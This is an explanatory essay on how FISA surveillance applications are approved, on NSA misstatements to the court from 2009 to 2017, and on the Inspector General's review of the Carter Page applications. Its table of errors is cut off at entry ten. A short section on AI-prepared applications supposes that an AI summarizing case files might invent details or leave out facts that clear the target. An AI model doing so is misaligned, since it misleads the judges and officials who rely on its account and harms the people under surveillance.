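# Misleading applications to surveillance courts, and how AI-drafted requests could be checked

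## How surveillance requests are approved on the government's account alone

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) is the United States law on wiretaps and secret searches for foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts how Congress passed it after a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that the executive branch had for years spied on people at home, without warrants, because of their political views. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), whose judges are federal district judges appointed to this extra duty by the Chief Justice. With few exceptions, the government must get approval from one of them before it may wiretap a suspected spy or terrorist inside the country.

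The court works in secret and normally hears only the government, which lawyers call an ex parte proceeding. It works this way because a wiretap is useless once its target knows about it, and judges also issue ordinary search warrants after hearing only the government. But this means the judge's decision rests on facts supplied by the side seeking approval. FBI supervisors, Justice Department lawyers and the Attorney General must agree to a request before the judge does. Anyone whose consent a request needs is an approver, and it matters how much each approver can know.

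### One application, step by step

Suppose an FBI agent suspects that an American citizen is working for a foreign intelligence service. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes what happens next in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021).

The case agent, who runs the investigation, fills in a FISA Request Form, describing the facts they think establish probable cause (a reasonable factual basis for a belief, well short of proof) and explaining why the FBI needs FISA powers. Supervisors and lawyers in the field office review the form first, followed by unit and section chiefs at headquarters, and then lawyers in the FBI's Office of the General Counsel.

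If they all approve, the request goes to a lawyer in the Office of Intelligence, part of the Justice Department's National Security Division. The lawyer drafts the application from the form and anything else the agent provides. The agent confirms that the draft is accurate, and a supervisor in the Office of Intelligence usually approves an advance version, the "read copy", for the court. Except in emergencies, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) require the government to submit this version at least seven days before it wants a ruling.

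The review during those seven days is the closest the process comes to cross-examination. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described it in a July 2013 letter to Senator Patrick Leahy. A lawyer on the court's staff evaluates the draft and often calls the government with questions or concerns. The lawyer then writes the judge an analysis of the application's weaknesses, and may suggest that the judge ask for more information, impose special reporting duties or grant a shorter period than the government requested. The judge reads the draft alongside the analysis and usually forms a preliminary view. If the government changes the text after that, it must point out the changes when it files the final version.

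Meanwhile, the FBI case agent reviews the final text of the FISA application and keeps a file of documents supporting every factual statement in it. The bureau's Woods procedures have required this file since 2001. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to obtain foreign intelligence, and that normal investigative techniques cannot reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General, or one of a few senior officials who may act in that role, approves the application. A federal officer swears to the facts.

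The judge decides whether to hold a hearing. Hearings take place in the court's secure facility, where the official who provided the facts appears with a government lawyer, and the judge may take testimony under oath. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* section, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent is using, or is about to use, the phone line, account or place to be monitored. Activity that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech, cannot by itself make a US person (chiefly a citizen or lawful permanent resident) an agent of a foreign power. The judge also checks the minimization procedures, which limit what the government may collect, keep and share about Americans. The judge reviews the senior official's certification much less strictly. If the target is a US person, the judge asks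 only whether the certification is "clearly erroneous".

An order against a US person lasts up to 90 days, and an order against a foreign agent who is not a US person lasts up to a year. To continue the surveillance, the government applies for a renewal, where practicable to the judge who issued the original order. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance before applying to the court but must apply within seven days.

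Probable cause, in the statute's words, is to be found "on the basis of the facts submitted by the applicant". The judge may demand more information, but a judge has to suspect a gap before asking about it. The papers that would raise the suspicion, such as interview notes, informant files and reports that point the other way, sit in the FBI's case file. The judge does not read that file or hear from the target, and in an ordinary application nobody argues against the government. (The court can appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer cleared for secrets, but seldom does so for a routine request.)

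Requiring several signatures is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because most of the later approvers work from what the case agent chose to pass on. A headquarters lawyer, the Attorney General and the judge can all reason well from the same incomplete facts and reach the same wrong answer. Facts can also be lost or distorted at more than one point between the file and the court. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019) responded to reports that FBI personnel had given false information to the Justice Department lawyers drafting the court papers, and had withheld facts that hurt the FBI's case. The reports concerned four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former campaign adviser to Donald Trump.

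### The duty of candor

In an ordinary lawsuit, a lawyer must not lie to the judge but has no general duty to present the other side's evidence, because the opponent does that. In an ex parte proceeding, no opponent is present to raise unfavorable facts, so the rules of professional conduct impose a heavier duty of candor on the lawyer who appears. States adopt Rule 3.3(d) for their own lawyers, and the version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch requires the lawyer to tell the court all material facts known to the lawyer that will enable an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". A government lawyer before the FISC must therefore disclose even the known facts that weigh most strongly against the government's request.

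Under the court's Rule 13, if the government discovers that it misstated a material fact to the court or left one out, it must immediately tell the judge in writing. It must explain the error and how it happened, correct the record, describe any changes to the surveillance, and propose what to do with information it has already gathered. The rule imposes a similar duty when officials have gone beyond what the judge allowed.

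In 2024 Congress put some of this into FISA itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the person swearing to an application must now certify that, to the best of their knowledge, a government lawyer has been told everything that might reasonably call its accuracy into question. The application must also include any potentially exculpatory information they know of.

What the government must disclose depends largely on the word "material". The court's rules do not define it, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* points out, and FBI policy treats a fact as material if it is relevant to the court's finding on probable cause. An agent who already believes that the target is a spy therefore first decides which facts bear on that question. Even to an honest agent, an innocent explanation that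 the agent has considered and found unconvincing will look irrelevant, and the judge, who might have found it convincing, never learns of it. Rule 13 does little to help, because it requires the government to correct errors only after discovering them and does not require anyone to look for them.

### Why errors seldom surface afterwards

Police also obtain ordinary search warrants and wiretaps without the target present. But if the case leads to a prosecution, the defendant will usually see the sworn statement behind the warrant and can challenge it under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision.

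To get a hearing under *Franks*, the defendant must make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the rest of the document would not have established probable cause. If the defendant proves this at the hearing, the court voids the warrant and excludes the evidence it produced. Innocent or careless mistakes are not enough. Although this standard is hard to meet, an officer drafting an ordinary warrant application knows that a defense lawyer may later go through it line by line.

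The target of a FISA application almost never gets to read it. Most targets never learn of the surveillance, because the government has to notify them only if it intends to use the results in a legal proceeding. Even then, the Attorney General can swear under section 106(f) of the act that disclosure would harm national security. The trial judge then reviews the papers without the defense, and may show the defendant parts of them only if that is necessary to rule accurately on whether the surveillance was legal.

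So a defendant who wants to use *Franks* has to identify a falsehood in a document they cannot read. In 2014 a federal trial judge in Chicago ordered the government to show its FISA application to the lawyers of Adel Daoud, who faced terrorism charges. It was the first order of its kind, and the appeals court reversed it within months. Appeals judge Ilana Rovner agreed with the reversal but acknowledged that courts had found no good way to reconcile *Franks* with FISA's secrecy.

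Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's Inspector General, drew the same contrast for a Senate committee. He testified that ordinary wiretaps and search warrants can face a later court challenge, whereas FISA orders "have not been subject to scrutiny through subsequent adversarial proceedings" (Horowitz 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*). The lack of successful challenges by defendants is therefore very weak evidence that applications are accurate. Evidence of errors has to come from elsewhere, mostly from the government's own reports to the court and from inspectors with access to the files.

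### Approving a program instead of a person

The orders discussed so far each cover one target. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, instead lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of non-US persons whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, with the compelled help of American phone and internet companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how approval works. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out the procedures for the surveillance, including rules on who may be targeted, how agencies must limit their handling of Americans' information, and when they may search what they have collected. The FISC either approves the certification and procedures for up to a year or orders the government to fix them.

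No judge considers the individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) puts their estimated number at 349,823 in 2025. For comparison, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General counted somewhat more than 7,000 FISA applications by the FBI between January 2015 and March 2020.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force stay valid until they run out, and the court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported in November that supporters want to revive the authority through the annual defense bill, a question still unresolved on 18 November. The March order remains unpublished, and EPIC, a privacy group, is suing for a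 court opinion that it says describes major compliance problems. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate order for each target once the certification expires, and more requests will have to go through the process that begins with a case agent's form.

A judge who approves a surveillance program, rather than surveillance of one person, has to trust the government's description of a system, including what a filter catches, who can search a database and when records are deleted. Rule 11 of the court's rules requires a memorandum explaining any new surveillance technique before the government asks to use it, and that memorandum may be most of what the judge ever learns about how the technique works. The lawyers who write it may not fully understand the system either. A false statement in an individual application mainly harms the target and the target's contacts,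 but a false statement about a collection system can affect everyone whose messages pass through it.

### Three kinds of failure

The government's account can mislead an approver in three ways, and each requires a different kind of work to detect. None of the terms implies intent to deceive. The examples are invented.

A misstatement is a claim in an application that is false or unsupported. For example, an application might include the claim that the target had dinner with a foreign intelligence officer in May, when the surveillance log shows that the target ate alone. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the claim with the document that should support it.

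An omission is a material fact that the agency held but left out of the application. For example, an application might rely on an informant without mentioning that another FBI office dropped the same informant for making up reports. Every sentence in such an application can be true and well documented, so checking each one against its supporting documents won't reveal the omission. Someone has to search the case file for material facts that the application doesn't mention.

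A system misdescription is a wrong account of how the agency's own collection or search system works. For example, an agency might tell the court that its database deletes Americans' calls after 30 days, while a backup copy keeps them for five years. Case files won't show this kind of error, so the reviewer needs access to the system itself, or an engineer who knows it and has read the court papers.

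### Applications prepared by AI

An AI-prepared application is a request whose facts an AI system selected, summarized or wrote, regardless of who signs it. The definition is deliberately broad. If an AI system condenses a case file into a two-page summary and an agent writes the whole request from that summary, the system has already made the most important choices about what to leave out.

The FBI's work on a FISA application consists largely of reading, sorting, summarizing and citing documents, which AI systems now do quickly and cheaply. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General called gathering support for each fact a "manual process" with an inherent risk of human error and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief. Software might do better, because it does not get tired and an agency could instruct it to search for facts that favor the target. It could also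 do worse, by inventing details or by following the theory of the agent who wrote its instructions and leaving out facts that do not fit.

FISA requires a federal officer to swear to the facts in an application, but nothing in its section on applications restricts how the officer obtains them, so it does not settle who may select them. The duty of candor is also hard to apply when an AI system does the selecting. Rule 3.3(d) covers facts known to the lawyer, and the 2024 provision on exculpatory information covers what the applicant or the person swearing to the application knows. Suppose an AI system reads three thousand documents and leaves out the one that clears the target. The agency held that document, so its absence is an omission by the definition above, but perhaps no person ever knew the fact, and everyone who signed could truthfully swear to having disclosed everything they knew.

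## Court opinions on NSA misstatements, 2009 to 2017

An agency can have information that is unknown to everyone who signs its court filings. The best-documented cases predate AI drafting and concern the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Between 2009 and 2017, judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) found several times that the government had given the court a false account of how NSA programs worked, or had reported violations late.

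### The telephone records and the alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began ordering telephone companies to give the NSA a daily copy of their call records. The records showed which number had called which and when, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people the FBI was not investigating, including Americans. Judge Reggie Walton later wrote in the court's *Order* (2009) that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse. The court had agreed because officials swore that the NSA needed the whole archive to find terrorists who keep changing phones, and because the government proposed strict rules for searching it.

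The most important rule let analysts access the "archived data" only with a phone number for which they had a reasonable, articulable suspicion of an association with one of the terrorist groups in the order. This meant they had to be able to state specific facts supporting the suspicion. NSA staff judged whether a number met this standard. In a process the NSA called contact chaining, analysts could trace an approved number's contacts, then those people's contacts, then a third ring.

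The NSA also used an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts, which it had developed before the first order. Each day its software compared the incoming records with this list and sent an alert if, for example, a listed foreign number had been in contact with an American one. If staff had already approved the listed number, the alert could also set off automatic chaining. Otherwise, the alert prompted someone to check whether the number met the standard, and chaining in the call records could not begin until that check was done.

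The NSA first told the court about the list in August 2006, in its first report on the program. It said it assessed every foreign number before listing it, listed only those that met the standard, and had 3,980 numbers on the list. It gave much the same description in every report until December 2008. In fact, nobody had approved most of the numbers. As of 15 January 2009, the NSA had approved 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11 percent. So every day since the program began, the NSA had been checking Americans' call records against numbers that the court's rule prohibited it from using.

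The reports also gave the wrong size for the list. In December 2008 the NSA reported that it contained 27,090 numbers. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explained that this figure came from a different table, in which the NSA recorded its approval decisions.

The error came to light on 9 January 2009, when Justice Department lawyers asked about the alerts during a briefing at the NSA and suspected that the answer did not match what the court had read. The NSA confirmed the facts by email, and the department told the court on 15 January. The department's lawyers had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions on the program, and the NSA found no record that anyone had raised the subject.

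Walton responded on 28 January with an order saying he was "exceptionally concerned about what appears to be a flagrant violation". He asked the government seven questions, including who had known, and said he was considering whether to hold officials in contempt or refer them for investigation. The Justice Department later sent the order to Congress with other papers from the case (Burton, 2009).

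### What "archived" meant

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, answered in a sworn declaration filed with the department's memorandum. He explained that people inside the NSA used the phrase "archived data" to mean records that had reached the database analysts search. The alert software compared numbers with incoming records before those records reached that database, so its designers believed that the court's rule did not apply yet.

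The NSA's lawyers did not correct them. On 25 May 2006, the day after the first order, the signals intelligence staff sent draft procedures to the general counsel's office. The draft showed that the software would compare listed numbers with the incoming records, but did not explicitly state that the list mixed approved and unapproved numbers. A lawyer agreed to it the same day and added a reminder that analysts must meet the suspicion standard before searching the archive.

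In August a managing attorney in the same office drafted the first report to the court and described the list wrongly. The attorney emailed the draft to colleagues on a Saturday, asking for someone to "make sure everything I have siad (sic) is absolutely true", but nobody corrected the description. The main reviewer on the signals intelligence side knew that some numbers on the list were unapproved but thought the description was legally correct, because the NSA did no chaining from those numbers. Later reports repeated the wrong description. Alexander added that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

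Other facts in Alexander's declaration fit this account less well. In April 2006, before the first order, the NSA's inspector general suggested that the order spell out the alert process, but the signals intelligence staff did not adopt the suggestion. Later that year, when the inspector general studied the program's controls, the same part of the agency wrongly told the inspector general's office that the listed numbers had been approved. Alexander also named the officials who knew or may have known that unapproved numbers were on the list, most of them since May 2006. Five of them were on the distribution list for the inaccurate reports, though he cautioned that they may not have known what the reports said.

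### Walton's response

Walton wrote that the NSA's reading of "archived" "strains credulity". He could not see why the court would make its main safeguard depend on whether the NSA had yet moved a record into a particular database. Since the NSA decided when and where to store the records, it could have avoided the rule whenever it liked. The NSA had also said that its lawyers' approval was unsurprising, because the alert procedures resembled those for its other collection. Walton answered that, if so, the root of the problem was that the NSA had treated Americans' call records like everything else it collected, not that it had misunderstood a word.

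By then the court had learned of other violations. During five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the call records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, without realizing which data they were searching. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software so that they had to deliberately turn on access to the call records. One analyst then failed to install the new version and searched with five unapproved numbers. Two others used 280 more unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009, after the training and with the new software in place.

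On 17 February the government told the court that it need take no further action. The next day the NSA discovered that a second automated tool had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The notice reporting this also disclosed that three more analysts had unknowingly searched the call records using fourteen unapproved numbers, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The government said that new software blocks had solved these problems. Walton replied that nobody inside or outside the NSA could yet say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying, and concluded that the rules had "never functioned effectively".

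Walton let the collection continue because the government insisted that it was vital to national security. But until the government restored the court's confidence, analysts could not search the data without the court's approval. The government had to request approval for each number and give its reasons. If a life was in imminent danger, it could search first and report to the court by five o'clock on the next business day. Walton also demanded evidence that the program was valuable enough to justify its intrusion on privacy. In nearly three years the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports containing 2,549 phone numbers, and the government could point to three new preliminary investigations. He did not find the mere opening of an investigation "particularly significant".

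The remedy moved the decision about each number from the NSA to a judge. It still relied on the NSA to know which of its tools accessed the data, which the agency had just got wrong twice. In September 2009 the court let the NSA approve numbers itself again. Congress ended the bulk collection of call records in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act.

### Internet metadata

Alexander also told the court in his declaration that the NSA had ordered a full engineering review of the telephone program, and similar reviews of some other activities. On 11 August 2009 the agency completed a review of its bulk collection of internet metadata, the addressing and routing information attached to messages. The court had allowed this collection since 2004, provided that the NSA took only certain types of data.

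The reviewers found that the NSA had been collecting types of data the court had not authorized from the start. Almost every record contained some, although the government had repeatedly assured the judges that it collected only what they had approved. Judge John Bates addressed the matter in an opinion from about 2010 and summarized it in a footnote to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011).

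Here the NSA's collection itself went beyond the orders, whereas with the telephone records it had searched lawfully collected data in a forbidden way. No rule about searching could therefore have prevented this violation, which lasted about five years, through repeated renewals. The government gave the same assurance each time, so a judge who read each renewal carefully would have found a consistent description.

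### Upstream collection

In 2011 the NSA got about 91 percent of the internet communications it collected under section 702 directly from internet companies. It intercepted the other 9 percent as they crossed the internet's main lines, which it calls "upstream" collection. The court had approved upstream collection on the understanding that the NSA was picking up individual messages to or from a target, or "about" one, meaning that the text mentioned the target's email address or other identifier.

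On 2 May 2011, while the court was reviewing the program's renewal, the government sent it a letter with "Clarification" in the title. The letter disclosed that the NSA collected whole internet "transactions". Data crosses the internet in small packets, and a transaction is a set of packets that a device can put together into something usable. A transaction might contain one email or many, as when a webmail service sends a user a screen full of messages at once. The NSA calls the second kind a multi-communication transaction.

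If one message in such a bundle contained a target's identifier, the NSA took the whole bundle. Its equipment generally could not distinguish a bundle from a single message. The NSA could therefore collect an American's unrelated messages, including those sent between people in the United States. The NSA had been collecting transactions since before the court first approved section 702 surveillance in 2008.

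The details came out over several months. The blog emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013) lists the early steps, beginning with the letter of 2 May and a request for more time. In its answers on 1 June, the government acknowledged that the equipment could not exclude some transactions. Bates sent further questions, then met Justice Department officials in July and told them he still had serious concerns and might not be able to approve the collection.

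Until then the government had said that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream data. NSA staff then reviewed by hand a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the more than 13.25 million the agency had collected in the first half of 2011. About 90 percent were single messages, which the reviewers set aside. The other 5,081 were bundles. Ten of these contained at least one wholly domestic message, and the reviewers could not tell whether another 224 did. From this the NSA estimated that it had collected between 996 and 4,965 bundles with domestic messages in six months, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

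Bates then asked about the single messages. The NSA gave no estimate, but said that domestic messages should be rarer among single messages than among bundles, and certainly no more common. So he applied the rate for bundles, which was 10 out of 5,081, or 0.197 percent. For about 11.9 million single-message transactions, that comes to roughly 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year.

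Bates concluded that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of domestic messages a year. Most of that total comes from this second calculation, which used an upper limit offered by the NSA as its rate. The reviewers had counted no domestic messages of that kind, so the true number could be much lower. The estimate for bundles is firmer because it rests on messages that people found and read, but its range is wide because there were only ten cases. Bates also estimated that the NSA collected tens of thousands of other messages involving Americans or people in the United States who had little or no connection to any target. That figure depends partly on assumptions too, such as that 1 percent of the 1.3 million bundles from foreign non-targets contained such a message.

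None of this justifies the government's earlier assurance. The program had been running for years, and the NSA found domestic messages the first time it systematically looked for them. In the footnote describing the internet metadata, Bates also wrote that he was "troubled" that the government had, for the third time in less than three years, disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program.

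### The ruling and the cleanup

The law required the NSA to have procedures reasonably designed to prevent it from intentionally collecting messages that it knew, at the time of collection, to be wholly domestic. The government argued that it collected such messages unintentionally, because its technical filters failed. Bates disagreed, because the equipment was working as the NSA had designed it and the NSA now knew that it would collect domestic messages. He still found that the procedures met this requirement, because the equipment could not recognize any particular message as domestic at the moment of collection. But he wrote that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the law.

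Bates rejected the rules for handling bundles after the NSA collected them. An analyst who opened a bundle had to assess only the messages they wanted to use. Unless someone recognized a domestic message in it, the rest of the bundle stayed in the database for at least five years, with no mark to warn the next analyst. Bates held that these rules violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Lawfare notes that he did not object in principle to collecting bundles, because he accepted that the technology made it unavoidable.

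The government had 30 days to fix the rules. From 31 October 2011, the NSA had to store the transactions most likely to contain domestic messages separately, and only specially trained analysts could clear them for general use. It also cut the storage period from five years to two. On 30 November, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that these changes had corrected the defects.

The data from before the change remained a problem because it is a crime to use or disclose information knowing that it came from unauthorized electronic surveillance. In April 2012 the government told the court that the NSA would delete all the earlier upstream data it could identify. By the time of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012), the NSA had finished deleting it. The NSA also planned to tell recipients of some past intelligence reports not to use them without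 permission, because it could not confirm that the reports relied only on properly collected messages. Some old data was in databases where the NSA could no longer tell where it came from. The court reasoned that the ban did not cover data that the NSA could not identify as unauthorized with reasonable effort. The court also wrote in the opinion that the government had "materially misrepresented" upstream collection.

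### The "lack of candor" of 2016

During the 2011 review, the government promised that analysts would not search upstream data using the names, email addresses or other identifiers of US persons, and the NSA's rules also banned such searches. On 24 October 2016, two days before the court's deadline for deciding on that year's renewal, the government told the court that analysts had broken this ban far more often than the court knew. The NSA's inspector general and its compliance office had both found the violations. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), the government reported them orally at first and in writing two days later.

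Nobody had mentioned these reviews at the court's 4 October hearing on compliance problems. At a hearing on 26 October, Lawfare reports, the court rebuked the government for an institutional "lack of candor". The inspector general had called the problem "widespread at all periods of review". The published opinion leaves out how many analysts and searches were involved.

Judge Rosemary Collyer found the account the government submitted on 3 January 2017 insufficient and extended the review a second time. She approved the program on 26 April, after the government agreed to stop collecting messages that were merely "about" a target. The intelligence agencies' notice, *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*, calls the searches "inadvertent".

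That word may describe the analysts who ran the searches, but it does not explain why the court heard so late. The main failure here was an omission, whereas in the three earlier cases the court had a wrong picture of a system. The judges knew what the ban covered but, unlike the agency's own inspectors, did not know how often analysts broke it. In 2017, a Senate committee asked about the delay. emptywheel's *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's "Lack of Candor" Accusations* puts the delay at ten months and finds that the NSA's deputy general counsel, Paul Morris, did not adequately explain it.

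### Deceit or misunderstanding

A judge who calls a statement a misrepresentation may mean only that it was false. Walton left open why the NSA's reports were false, writing that they had kept the court from acting "regardless of what factors contributed". The Justice Department argued that nobody should face criminal contempt, because that requires a willful violation and no facts showed one. Some readers of these opinions do see deliberate concealment. emptywheel argues that the NSA tried to hide the violations disclosed in 2016, and complains that Collyer imposed no consequences. Georgetown Law's index of the court's opinions summarizes the 2011 ruling as a finding that the NSA "misled the Court".

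Misunderstanding explains the NSA's misstatements about the alert list better than deception does. The NSA volunteered the description of a process that its original application had never mentioned, which someone trying to deceive the court would be unlikely to do. The attorney who wrote the description asked colleagues to check it. Someone who knew the difference between the alert list and the table of approvals also had little to gain by reporting the size of one as the size of the other, so the people writing to the court probably thought they were the same thing. When the Justice Department's lawyers asked about the alerts, they got an accurate answer.

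This evidence calls for caution because most of it comes from an agency defending itself against possible contempt. All three misdescriptions also made the NSA's conduct look more restrained than it was, which honest mistakes would not obviously do. But people notice some mistakes sooner than others. If lawyers had told engineers that the court allowed less than it did, analysts would have lost access to data and complained at once. When the system does more than the court allows, nobody inside the agency is inconvenienced, and the error can last for years. Over time, innocent errors in the agency's favor will therefore outnumber the others.

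Bates described what the government got wrong in the 2011 case but hardly discussed how it happened, so his opinion does not strongly support either reading. The 2016 case gives the best grounds for suspicion, because part of the NSA knew of the violations months before the court did. But officials may have delayed because they wanted to understand the problem before reporting it. The court's rebuke for a lack of candor fits that explanation as well as it fits concealment, since the duty of candor applies even before an agency finishes its own inquiry.

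Some NSA staff knew what was on the alert list, and some of them were supposed to receive the reports describing it, but nobody made sure that they checked the incorrect passage, so punishing liars would not have prevented the error.

### Errors the court never hears about

No judge discovered the error in any of these cases. The errors came to light through a lawyer's question at a briefing in 2009, an engineering review later that year, a letter from the government in 2011, and the NSA's own inspectors in 2016. ExposeFacts' *Institutional Lack of Candor*, an advocacy text, points out that the court has no independent means of verifying compliance and must rely on the government to report its own violations. Judges could press hard once they knew of a problem, and Bates got a statistical sample out of the NSA that way, although the NSA drew the sample and its staff read it.

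The opinions therefore cannot show how often the government misdescribes its systems. The three cases in under three years include only errors that someone found and disclosed, and there is no figure for how many other descriptions were accurate or how many errors went unnoticed. The cluster from 2009 to 2011 may partly reflect better detection, since the telephone case led the NSA to examine its systems more closely. A long stretch without such disclosures would be equally hard to interpret, because the descriptions might have become accurate or people might have stopped comparing them with the software. The same difficulty arose again in 2025 and 2026, in a dispute over filter tools.

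## The Inspector General's investigation of the Carter Page applications

The NSA's errors came out one at a time, mostly in the government's own letters to the court. Investigators from outside the FBI reviewed the files on the Carter Page wiretap applications and compared what the bureau had known with what it had told the judges.

Page lived in Moscow from 2004 to 2007 and volunteered as a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved surveillance of him on 21 October 2016 and renewed it on 12 January, 7 April and 29 June 2017, with a different judge ruling each time. The surveillance lasted about eleven months. Prosecutors never charged Page with anything (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court won't revive ex-Trump aide's suit over secret surveillance*).

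The fullest account of the four applications is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019). The Office's investigators examined more than one million documents and conducted over 170 interviews with more than 100 witnesses. They compared the information the FBI had when it filed each application with the application's text, then asked the lawyers who had worked on it whether they would have told the court about the missing facts. The lawyers' answers let the investigators judge whether the omissions were material without relying on the agents' opinion.

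The investigators could not compel people outside the Justice Department to talk, and two refused. James Comey, the FBI's director at the time of the first three applications, no longer had a security clearance when they interviewed him, so they could not show him classified papers to refresh his memory. They examined what the FBI knew about the reliability of the allegations against Page, not whether the allegations were true.

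### The case for probable cause

On 31 July 2016 the FBI opened an investigation, code-named Crossfire Hurricane, into whether people in Trump's campaign were coordinating with Russia. A friendly foreign government had reported that George Papadopoulos, another campaign adviser, had suggested in a conversation that Russia had offered to help the campaign by anonymously releasing information damaging to Hillary Clinton.

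In August the team asked about a FISA order against Page. Horowitz told the Senate that FBI lawyers thought the evidence for probable cause was a "close call". The bureau did not file. Then on 19 September the team received six reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer who ran a consulting firm and had been an FBI source since 2013. Fusion GPS, Glenn Simpson's investigative firm in Washington, had hired him to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The team went back to the FBI's lawyers the same day, and two days later the bureau told the Justice Department it was ready to apply.

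The application made five points to show that Page was a Russian agent:

- Russia was trying to influence the election.
- Russia had tried to coordinate with the campaign, according to the foreign government's report about Papadopoulos.
- Page had a history of contacts with Russian intelligence officers.
- Page was coordinating with Russia on the election, according to Steele.
- Page had told an FBI informant in October that Russians would give him an "open checkbook" for a think tank.

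The fourth point relied entirely on Steele. He reported that on a trip to Moscow in July, Page had secretly met Igor Sechin, the head of the oil company Rosneft, and Igor Divyekin, a senior official. He also reported that Page was the go-between for Russia and Paul Manafort, then Trump's campaign manager, in a "well-developed conspiracy". Steele got all of this from a person the investigators call the Primary Sub-source, who had gathered it from others.

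The FBI never corroborated Steele's specific allegations against Page. Its Woods procedures required only proof that an application accurately repeated what a source had said. The judge therefore had to decide how much to trust Steele, and knew little about him except what the FBI chose to report.

### What the approvers asked

More senior officials than usual read this application. Stuart Evans, who oversaw the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence, kept asking whether Steele was working for Trump's opponents. His questions led to a footnote stating that the FBI "speculates" that the person who hired Steele wanted material to discredit Trump's campaign. Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates read a draft, and her staff asked for changes so that the judge would not think the FBI had evidence against current campaign members. Comey read the final version and had no questions.

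The court's legal adviser sent four comments. In one, the adviser asked how Steele got his network of sub-sources. Another led the government to clarify a sentence about Steele's other reporting, and the remaining two concerned accounts or equipment that Page was thought to use. The government answered, and dropped one item because its information was stale. Judge Rosemary Collyer then signed the orders as drafted, without a hearing.

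These questions were sensible but did not bring out the missing facts. The approvers read Page's "open checkbook" remark without the denials he made in the same recorded conversation. The Inspector General found no evidence that the FBI had told Yates or the Justice Department's supervisors about those denials, or about its investigation of one of Steele's sub-sources. Yates later told the investigators that the application had not been a close call legally, which was a reasonable view given the facts she had.

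### Seventeen errors

The Inspector General identified seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application, and the government repeated all seven in the three renewals. Ten more appeared in at least one renewal. Entries 1 to 7 in the table come from the first application. If an entry involves both an omission and a misstatement, the last column gives the main one.

| | What the FBI held | What it told the court | Kind |
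|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. He had told it about a Russian intelligence officer he knew, and its employee judged him candid. | Page's contacts with that officer, as evidence against him. Nothing about the agency. | Omission |
| 2 | The FBI had corroborated only some of Steele's earlier information, and prosecutors had never used it in court. | Steele's reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". | Misstatement |
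| 3 | Steele had called "Person 1", a key sub-source, a "boaster" who might embellish. The FBI had just opened a counterintelligence investigation of Person 1. | Person 1's claims, without either fact. | Omission |
| 4 | Steele had said that he also gave his reports to the State Department. | Steele had shared his findings only with his client and the FBI, so the FBI did not believe that he had given them directly to Yahoo News for an article on Page. | Misstatement |
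| 5 | In September 2016 Papadopoulos told an FBI informant that, to his knowledge, nobody in the campaign was working with Russia or WikiLeaks to release emails. | His reported remark about a Russian offer, without the denial. | Omission |
| 6 | In August 2016 Page told an informant that he had "literally never met" Manafort. | Page was Manafort's go-between with Russia. | Omission |
| 7 | In October 2016 Page told an informant that he had not met Sechin or Divyekin and did not know who Divyekin was. | Remarks from the same conversation that seemed incriminating, and a claim that Page gave no specific details to refute the reported meetings. | Omission |
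| 8 | In January 2017 the Primary Sub-source contradicted key parts of Steele's reports. | The FBI had interviewed this person and found them "truthful and cooperative". | Omission |
| 9 | In June 2017 the other agency referred the FBI back to its records on Page. | Still nothing about the agency. | Omission |
| 10 | People who had worked with Steele said that he did not report in bad faith but showed poor judgment. | Steele was reliable. | Omission |
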